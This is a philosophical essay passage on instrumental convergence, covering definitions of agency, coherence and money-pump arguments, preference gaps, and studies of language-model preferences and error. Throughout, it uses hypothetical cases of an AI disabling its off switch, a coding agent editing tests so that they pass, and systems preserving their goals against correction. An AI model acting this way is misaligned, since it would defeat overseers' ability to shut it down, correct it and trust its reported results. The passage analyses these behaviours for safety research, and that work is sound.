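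Both versions leave open what the desires are about. A system might want only to finish the current sentence, or to follow a rule regardless of the results. Convergence could follow only if the account also required desires about outcomes and plans long enough for resources to be useful.

### Habits and goals

Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, where a system separately represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, from habitual control, where it learns the value of the actions themselves. Q-learning, a standard method for training a program by reward, shows how a habit forms. The program stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in situation *s*, as an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each action it moves this number in the direction of the error

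R + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation, *a*′ the best action there, and γ a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot can pick up a coin, which earns 1 and ends the round, or a key, which earns nothing but opens a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update removes the whole error. The first time the robot opens the chest, the error is 10, so opening it gets a value of 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. The robot now values picking up the key at 9 and the coin at most 1, so it takes the key.

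Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this sensitivity to instrumental value is what makes a system an agent. On his definition, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode. The robot qualifies. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, does not. It learned from the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

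Unlike the behavioural scores, Butlin's definition therefore includes instrumental behaviour from the start. But the robot's nine points for the key don't record what the key is for, so if someone empties every chest, the robot will go on collecting keys until further experience lowers the number. A planner that stored "the key opens the chest" and "the chest is worth 10" separately could stop as soon as it learned that the chests were empty. Psychologists test animals for this difference with outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal still works for it.

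A habit can produce convergent behaviour only where training has already rewarded that behaviour. A robot whose battery often ran out during training may learn to recharge, but it would have to plan to work out, in a new situation, that an engineer's off switch is also a threat. Butlin's definition counts both habit-driven and planning systems as agents if they learn, even if the planning system looks only a few steps ahead.

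### Six abilities

Some AI safety researchers reject purely behavioural definitions of goals for three reasons. First, every behaviour maximises some utility function. Second, the intentional stance works best for an observer who already knows which goals are likely, and experience with people and ordinary machines is a poor guide to a neural network with a trillion parameters. Third, a system can try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it, so its actions may be weak evidence of what it was trying to do. This third objection is weaker against measures that allow for mistakes, such as those of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues, although both have to assume a particular pattern of mistakes.

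The alternative is to define goals by the kind of thinking a system does. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This is a promising start, but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a person making plans from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by many small adjustments.

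A looser definition lists six abilities, all of which come in degrees. Each of them removes a way in which convergence could fail:

| Ability | What the system does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | It never infers that switching it off would end its work |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | It overlooks means that pay off several steps later |
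| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | It follows a rule that forbids a useful means |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | It has little use for more resources than the next task needs |
| Coherence | Acts as a whole on the plan it judges best | Its parts undo each other's work |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | It gives up, or repeats itself, when someone blocks its first plan |

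A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic jams chooses by outcomes to a limited extent, but it has few of the other abilities. A system that learned only from third-person descriptions might have a detailed model of the world that does not include itself. On this view, agency doesn't automatically come with intelligence, and training has to select for it. Training in complex environments, where long-term strategies earn more reward, probably would.

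The scale of a system's goals need not match the scale of its training. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. Similarly, an agent rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as it can get anywhere.

The list doesn't refer to human-set goals, and it excludes rocks. Its main weakness is that it is hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure self-awareness or coherence from the inside of a network. It also builds much of the argument about power-seeking into the definition. If a system has all six abilities and a goal that resources would serve, little is left to prove, and the remaining dispute is whether real systems fit the description. The content of the goal still matters, because a system with all six abilities might never seek power if its goal is to stay subordinate to people.

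### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This suggests testing a system by changing the effects of an action and checking whether the system adapts its behaviour.

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold. If an engineer rewires the heater to blow cold air, the thermostat still switches it on and leaves it running as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room is hot. The thermostat and its designers together do adapt, and the goal that explains this, a warm room, belongs to the designers.

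Suppose a robot has learned to reach a charging point by turning left, and its policy is now fixed because training has ended. If someone swaps its controls so that "left" turns it right, it will drive away from the charger. Had the swap come before training, the robot would have learned the opposite command. The robot and its training process therefore pass the test together, but the finished robot fails it alone. A different robot, trained with controls that changed from day to day, might try each command, observe its effect and then head for the charger. That robot would pass without further training.

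The causal definition and Butlin's can classify the same machine differently. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after its training stops, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. He denies that a program is an agent if it only plans with a model that a programmer gave it, since it has learned nothing. Such a planner can pass the causal test if someone updates its model. The causal definition is more useful for studying convergence in this case, because a chess robot that plans its way past an off switch is just as hard to switch off whether it learned its model of the building or a programmer wrote it.

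The coding agent appears to change its policy when the effects of its actions change. When someone locks the test file so that editing it no longer produces a passing report, the agent repairs the function instead. But an agent that can see the lock may only be applying the same policy to a different input. The experimenter has to decide which changes the system is allowed to learn about, and whether to count its training as part of the system.

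Even a clear pass would not establish convergence. A robot that relearns its controls on the way to a charger adapts to reach a goal a few metres away. Convergence would require a system to adapt in the same way for outcomes that are far away, and to keep the same goal while its means change.

### Goals from selection or design

Some philosophers of biology explain a heart's function by its history. In their view, hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump blood. Butlin extends the idea to learning, which also preserves what has the right effects. He separates functions from goals, since a heart has a function but is not an agent. He argues that the right kind of learning or selection history can give a whole system goals, and with them a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

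A thermostat has no such history of its own, so the only purpose we can attribute to it is the one its makers had. Humans set that goal, and it fails the test of staying the same when people's wants change but the system does not. If a sculptor had built an identical device as an ornament, it would have a different purpose even though it switched the same heater at the same temperatures.

Training can reward something other than what a system's makers intended. On an account based on selection, the coding agent's goal is what its training rewarded, passing tests, which fits its edit better than the goal of writing a working program does. But passing tests is still an objective that a grader imposed. The problem is clearer with the agent that collected unnecessary keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys survived its training because keys opened chests, so a selection-based account implies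 that its goal was to open chests. But to predict what it does when keys are plentiful, an observer needs to know that it goes after keys.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system behaves as intended during training and safety testing but has learned a goal that leads it to behave differently once in use. If that can happen, a system's history is evidence about its goal, but having that goal cannot mean having that history. This possibility also counts against an argument by Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, that current AI systems are not genuine agents because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. People choose the training objective, but they don't directly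 choose what a network learns from it.

Butlin considers a case that is difficult for any account that attributes goals based on a system's history. One program learns to navigate by trial and error, and another learns to copy the first one's moves from labelled examples. Butlin counts only the first as an agent. The difference may matter in situations the copy never saw in training, where it might not act sensibly. If the copying is exact, though, both programs will seek resources or neither will, so predicting their behaviour doesn't require knowing which is the copy.

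### Tendencies that nobody intended

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts that an artefact's ends always come from people, but argues that artefacts can still have tendencies their makers did not intend. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an inner source of change, and artefacts, whose ends come from outside. An oak grows by its own nature, but the wood in a bed has no natural tendency to become a place to sleep.

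Once someone imposes an end, however, other things become necessary for it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. A bed has to be stable and roughly horizontal, though wood has no tendency to be either. Fourie applies this to a system that is rewarded in training for long-term planning and then works where resources are scarce. Acquiring resources can become necessary for its imposed end, even if no designer listed it as a goal. The ends of trainers, companies and users may also conflict, and their combination may require things none of them asked for.

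Other tendencies arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request, a quirk of the training data and a fault in the infrastructure can together produce behaviour that nobody intended. Fourie concludes that debugging cannot eliminate instrumental goals, which are features of complex artefacts, and that people should instead manage them, for example by shortening planning horizons.

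His argument shows that the convergence thesis can hold even if humans set every final goal. The chess robot has reason to stay switched on no matter who gave it the goal of playing chess. But hypothetical necessity supports only Thorstad's *Goal Realization*, the claim about what would help a system achieve its goals. A house needs bricks, but that need doesn't make them arrive. Similarly, a system acquires resources only if training or its own planning has led it to do so, and Fourie says only that a learned policy may come to use this means. "Necessary" is also often too strong, since extra resources usually make a goal easier to reach without being indispensable.

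### Whether an agent has a single goal

All these accounts allow a system to have several goals, while the usual examples of convergence give it one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that assuming a single goal is a basic mistake. Evolution has given animals many "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms also guide behaviour in different circumstances, and nothing combines them into one utility function. A person may eat freely when hungry, then remember wanting to lose weight when less hungry.

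Heylighen thinks that language models resemble people in this respect, because they learn from texts by authors with many different values. They also choose each step for its plausibility in context. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore not propose using human bodies as material, however much that might increase production. He adds that a strict maximiser could not exist, because it would have to compare too many sequences of actions. Even chess has about 4 × 10^88 sequences, assuming 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, and the number in the real world is unlimited.

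The argument from computation rules out only a perfect maximiser. Chess programs pursue the single goal of winning and play better than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Similarly, an agent can notice that an off switch is an obstacle without listing every possible obstacle.

Having several goals does not remove the reasons for convergence either, since the same means can serve all of them. An agent that wants to play chess, write poems and please its owner can do none of these while it is switched off. Heylighen's own account of people supports this reply, since he says they have no single utility function but still compete for wealth, power and status. He attributes that competition to a survival drive that evolution gave to organisms and not to AI. But the convergence thesis concerns instrumental goals, which an agent can adopt without that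 drive.

Learning from human texts does not remove all the risk either. Bengio and colleagues warn that a generalist agent with superhuman abilities could be seriously dangerous even with only ordinary human instincts of self-preservation. Later training can also change which steps a model treats as plausible. Coding agents sometimes edit a test to match a wrong answer, although most programming texts don't recommend this.

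Heylighen is more persuasive about extreme behaviour. He argues that an organism's competing concerns hold back any solution that only one of them favours. Suppose the chess robot has a second goal, leaving other people's equipment alone, which it weighs as heavily as 45 games of chess. Disabling the switch would raise its expected games from 50 to 90, a gain of only 40, so it now leaves the switch alone. It would disable the switch if the gain were 400 games. A second goal therefore protects people only if it outweighs what the agent could gain by ignoring it, and a more capable agent can usually gain more.

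That robot still trades off its two goals at a fixed rate, so one utility function can describe it. Heylighen claims that organisms have no fixed rate, and that which goals outweigh others depends on the situation. A robot without a fixed rate might disable the switch on Monday and repair it on Tuesday. It could pursue the same means as a maximiser for a while, but long projects such as accumulating resources would suffer whenever its priorities changed.

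## Defining rational as having consistent preferences

Under definitions of rationality as coherence, an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent with each other, whatever they are preferences for. These definitions start from cases such as a robot that disables its off switch on Monday and repairs it on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between. An observer can tell that the robot has wasted its effort without knowing its goals, because the second choice undoes the first.

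In the usual form of the definition, a rational agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls this a substantive assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational, but one that assumes nothing about the content of final goals, since a maximiser can rank final outcomes in any order. A machine's preferences would stay just as consistent if people changed their minds about what it should do.

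### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a few conditions on preferences are enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. The conditions concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. There are four axioms:

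- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, though short of certain. When that chance is low enough, it will keep Y.

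According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. For example, the coding agent might prefer a working program to an edited test, and an edited test to a failing report. On a scale where the working program has a utility of 1 and the failing report has a utility of 0, the edited test has a utility of 0.8 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of a working program and a 20% chance of a failing report. The agent must then prefer attempting a repair to editing the test if the repair has a 90% chance of success, but not if the chance is 70%. The agent would satisfy the axioms equally well if its indifference point were 10%, or if it liked failing reports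 best.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the prediction that AI will maximise expected utility. The system might contain a utility function and use it to calculate expected utility, or it might only behave as if it did. He uses the second meaning, which is enough for predicting behaviour, and treats preferences as dispositions to choose.

### Money pumps

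The standard argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is the money pump, since the theorem itself does not show this. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it B, then C, then A, collecting $1 for each swap. The agent then has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

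An agent loses by swapping only if it gives up something it would rather keep. For a machine that counts sand, that could be a minute of counting time. If the agent doesn't mind what it gives up, or enjoys swapping, it has lost nothing by its own standards.

This pump also works only on an agent that considers one swap at a time. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and refusing one ends the trading. It can see that if it accepts C, it will also accept A and end up back with A. It therefore stops at B, having paid 1 for something it prefers to A. For this reason, *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) requires that a pump make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance what decisions it would face.

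### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used arguments of this kind to predict what advanced AI will be like. His Arbital essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that an AI would have a reason to follow expected utility theory, apart from the theory's popularity with academics, because departing from it is wasteful. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, summarises the idea by saying that an agent that departs from the theory follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Training and engineering tend to remove waste, so a heavily optimised system should end up looking like an expected-utility maximiser.

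Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove the inconsistencies that people could easily predict. A strongly optimised system might still have inconsistencies that only a more intelligent observer could find, and he doesn't claim that it would be perfectly consistent.

Bales breaks the simple version of the argument into three premises: an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a sure loss, advanced AI will not be open to such losses, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Riley Harris, in a summary of the paper, reports that Bales rejects all three. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for the first premise and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does,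 but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

Money-pump arguments could fill this gap, but they rely on further assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thornley thinks one of these assumptions probably doesn't hold for advanced AI.

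### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's objection concerns completeness, which requires an agent with no preference between two things to be indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

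Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It can take A at once, or give it up and then choose between B and A−. Its preferences allow it to give up A and then choose A−. If it does both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less than it could have had.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it may not take A−, so it takes B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B.

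If an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can look ahead, the rule protects it from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to choose what it likes less. Suppose the rule excludes B because the agent earlier turned down something better, A, and the only remaining option, C, is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything the agent could reach by giving up A was then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have given it up.

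A simpler rule, to swap only for something strictly better, doesn't work as well. An agent holding the egg would refuse the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, so it would miss out on the dollar.

One reply is that the agent looks complete from the outside. It gave up A for B and then refused A−, as if it ranked B first, A second and A− third. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model what an AI does, though he doesn't develop the point. But an observer who can restart the agent with no memory of earlier trades may be able to find the gap in its preferences. If the agent sometimes takes the album over the egg plus a dollar, and sometimes takes the egg minus a dollar over the album, no single ranking of the three fits. So whether the agent counts as complete depends partly on whether the observer sees one run or many.

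An agent may have a gap where the argument for convergence requires a preference. Suppose the chess robot has a gap between being switched off and playing any number of games. If the engineer wasn't going to switch it off, it plays ten more games by leaving the switch alone. If the engineer was going to switch it off, the robot has no preference between the results. So it has no reason to give up ten games to disable the switch, and under Thornley's rule it is as safe from sure losses as a maximiser is.

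Bales reports that the literature contains sure-loss arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This agent will pay a penny to remove a chance of C, whether that chance is one in ten or one in a billion. That may be foolish, but the penny does remove the risk of C, so the agent's loss isn't certain. Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such payments.

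Continuity requires an agent to be willing to trade off any goal for enough of another, so there must be some number of games for which the chess robot would damage other people's equipment. A robot that accepted no risk of damage for any number of games would violate continuity, but no known money pump works against it. The argument from losses therefore doesn't rule out agents with firm prohibitions. However, a robot that followed this prohibition literally could hardly move, because almost any movement carries some risk of damage.

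### Consistent preferences without a goal

An agent can satisfy all four axioms without having a goal in the ordinary sense because, as Shah argues, any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. The money pump argument has the same weakness. An agent that pays 3 to go from A to B to C and back to A may prefer histories in which it makes those swaps. Or it may care how it got A, and so value the A it ends with differently from the A it started with. An observer must decide which differences between outcomes count before concluding that the agent has cyclic preferences.

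The theorem also does little to explain why the chess robot disables its switch. In a world without chance, the independence and continuity axioms would constrain almost nothing, so the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking. If the robot in that world knew that the engineer was going to switch it off, it would still have a reason to prevent this, because of what it values rather than because of the axioms.

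Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that preferences for circular histories are logically possible but unlikely to survive training. When training grades a system on results, going round in circles wastes time and energy and lowers the score. This is a good reason to expect a trained system to care about outcomes, and it probably applies to coding agents, whose reward depends on the state of a test report. But it relies on a fact about training that the axioms don't include, so a definition based on coherence would have to add that the agent's preferences are about outcomes and specify which ones.

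AI Impacts also makes the more modest claim that coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could exist but be too weak to make a system fully goal-directed. Its overview, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, and treats the difference between entities that become more coherent and those that don't as a separate question.

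Tarsney is sceptical of the argument from losses but still assumes expected-utility maximisation. These positions are compatible because one can define a rational agent as a maximiser and work out what it would do without predicting that AI systems will be rational in this sense. The results then apply to a real system only to the extent that its preferences are consistent.

### Preferences in language models

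Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the consistency of preferences in 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always said "A" would be counted as having no preference.

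To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the averages and variances to some of the answers and checked how well they predicted others. The better the prediction, the closer the model's answers are to a single ranking.

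The predictions and the transitivity of preferences both improved with model scale. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how likely the preferences among them were to form a cycle. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the models on lotteries. A maximiser's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should equal the average of its utilities for the two results, and models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, came closer to this. The same was true when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates. Larger models also valued intermediate states more consistently with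 what those states were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities of moving from one state to another with unrealistic ones.

All this is evidence of consistency, and the measure of consistency doesn't depend on what anyone wanted the models to prefer. Human goals enter only through the measure of capability, MMLU, which scores a model against answers that people chose. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, the models may have learned much of their ranking from human authors, but that would not make their preferences any less consistent.

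The study provides weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, and a firm preference rules out a gap for that pair of outcomes. But when a model's answers vary, a forced choice can't show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap. To find out, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and ask again, as with the dollar and the egg.

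Another limitation is that the models mostly stated preferences about imaginary outcomes. The coding agent might say every time that it prefers a working program to an edited test, and still edit the test. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities don't explain a large share of the choices, and the choices were still hypothetical.

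Models with more consistent preferences did not show a general liking for power. The larger models tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with scale. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strong preferences were reversed, which resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

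### Random errors and the target that defines them

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a less tidy picture by measuring how models fail. They divide a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

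Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. On all of the tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the result isn't just due to harder questions taking longer.

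Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right direction more quickly than they learned to follow it consistently.

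Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This "more" is relative, because error-incoherence is the fraction of error that comes from variance, and that fraction can rise while the variance itself falls. If a small model's error is 40 and half of it is variance, and a large model's error is 4 and three quarters of it is variance, the fraction rises from 50% to 75%, but the variance falls from 20 to 3, so the large model is steadier in practice.

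The fraction also depends on a human-set target. Hägele and colleagues state that bias is "only defined relative to a target", and their targets are correct answers and passed unit tests. Suppose a function should return 7. One agent always writes a function that returns 5, and another writes one that returns 5 half the time and 9 the other half. Now suppose the user had wanted 5 all along:

| Agent's results | Target | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
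|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 or 9, equally often | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 5 or 9, equally often | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The second agent behaves the same way in both cases, but its error-incoherence falls from 1 to 0.5 because the user wanted something else. Error-incoherence therefore can't define irrationality without relying on human goals. Variance alone might be able to, since the agent's variance stays at 4.

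In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues used variance alone. They asked the models open-ended questions about AI safety, converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how widely the vectors were scattered. This measurement required no target, and the scatter again increased with the length of the reasoning. The result is the most useful for a goal-free definition, but variance is not the same as inconsistent preferences. A program that prints the same letter forever has zero variance, while a perfectly coherent agent that is indifferent between two repairs may choose differently each time.

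The two papers measure different kinds of consistency, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated one-letter answers to infer a model's underlying preference ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much separate attempts at longer tasks varied. A model can have a stable ranking on average and still act erratically over a hundred steps. The convergence thesis depends on both kinds of consistency, since an agent that gathers resources over months has to want roughly the same thing throughout and keep its random errors from piling up.

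Agents may be able to correct such errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Still, it can often check a plan several times before acting. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents would have to be tested to find out how much they correct themselves over long tasks.

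Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that with a badly specified objective it would come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The agent that edits its tests is an example. If it edits them every time, its error is all bias when the target is a working program, but it makes no error when the target is a passing report. An observer could replace the human-set target with a goal attributed to the agent, and bias would then measure how far the agent consistently falls short of its own goal. But an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fall short by choosing poor means.

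## Defining rational as taking the means to one's goals

Under the means-end principle, a rational agent takes suitable means to its goals, whatever they are. A robot whose goal is to count sand violates this principle if it works in the dark beside a lamp it could switch on, even if it consistently ranks every outcome by the number of grains it counts. The standard comes from the robot's own goal, so it doesn't depend on what people want. But the principle leaves open whether an agent may drop a goal instead of pursuing it, and what makes something a means to a goal.

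### Taking the means or giving up the goal

Suppose a robot has the goal of playing chess tonight and has to charge its battery first. On the narrow reading of the principle, if an agent has a goal, it must take the necessary means, so the robot must charge. On the wide reading, an agent must either take the necessary means or give up the goal, so the robot could also comply by giving up the goal of playing. On both readings, the robot violates the principle if it keeps the goal, knows that it has to charge, and doesn't charge.

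The narrow and wide readings have different implications when the means to a goal is keeping that goal. A robot that stops wanting to play chess probably won't play any, so keeping the goal is usually necessary for achieving it. On the narrow reading, the robot must therefore keep its goal, while on the wide reading it must only keep the goal or give it up, which it will do whatever happens. So rationality on the wide reading can't require an agent to protect its goals. Goal preservation is one of the five instrumental values on Bostrom's list, and it matters for safety because a system that protects its goals would resist people's attempts to correct them.

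### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality by failing to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons its goal no longer has that goal when it fails to take the means, so there is no time at which it is irrational.

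In an example from the discussion of Southan's forum post *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She has failed by the goal she had on Monday, but Southan and colleagues count only failures by the goals a person has when she acts, so by their standard Ronya hasn't failed.

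Southan grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. In Thorstad's terms, *Goal Realization* can still be true of goal preservation. The argument rules out only one way to argue for *Goal Pursuit*, since an agent could see that keeping its goal would help achieve it and still give it up without being irrational.

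A short critique quoted in the discussion raises the most obvious objection. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. According to the critique, she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still has the goal and her choice will leave the wall unpainted.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this. They agree that an agent normally may not deprive itself of a means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will never fail at a goal it has at the time. According to the critique, though, an agent is irrational because it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, not because it fails to achieve the goal, and Marian fails to take the necessary means on the first day.

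The critique seems right about Marian. Even the wide reading doesn't excuse her, since she leaves the button alone without giving up the goal. It would excuse someone who dropped the goal on the spot. Southan and colleagues need their exception to excuse Marian too, and the fact that her failure comes late is a weak reason for it. If she threw away her only tin of paint on the first day, that failure would also come late, and they would call it irrational.

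Other replies concern how an agent values the future. Write *s*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t* and Vₜ for the agent's goal at that time, expressed as a utility function. An agent could choose now between two ways of adding up the future:

- Σ V₀(*s*ₜ), which judges every later state by the goal it has now
- Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ), which judges each state by the goal it will have then

An agent that maximises the first sum has a reason to keep its goal. This is Omohundro's argument for protecting a utility function, and *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets it out for a pure maximiser. An agent that maximises the second sum would do best to adopt a very easy goal at once. Commenters thought Southan must be assuming that the agent either maximises the second sum or hardly looks ahead. He denied both, saying that abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anything and merely doesn't dissatisfy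 anything. His reply suggests an agent that counts only failures at goals it still has. Ronya would count no failures whether she kept her goal or abandoned it, so means-rationality lets her do either.

The timing problem therefore doesn't affect an agent defined as a maximiser of the first sum, because such an agent already judges the whole future by its present goal. One commenter argued that AI systems will probably be like this, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found the argument plausible but pointed out that it concerns the systems people are likely to build, while the convergence thesis is meant to cover any rational agent, however alien. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds a bias towards desire preservation, even among agents with randomly selected desires.

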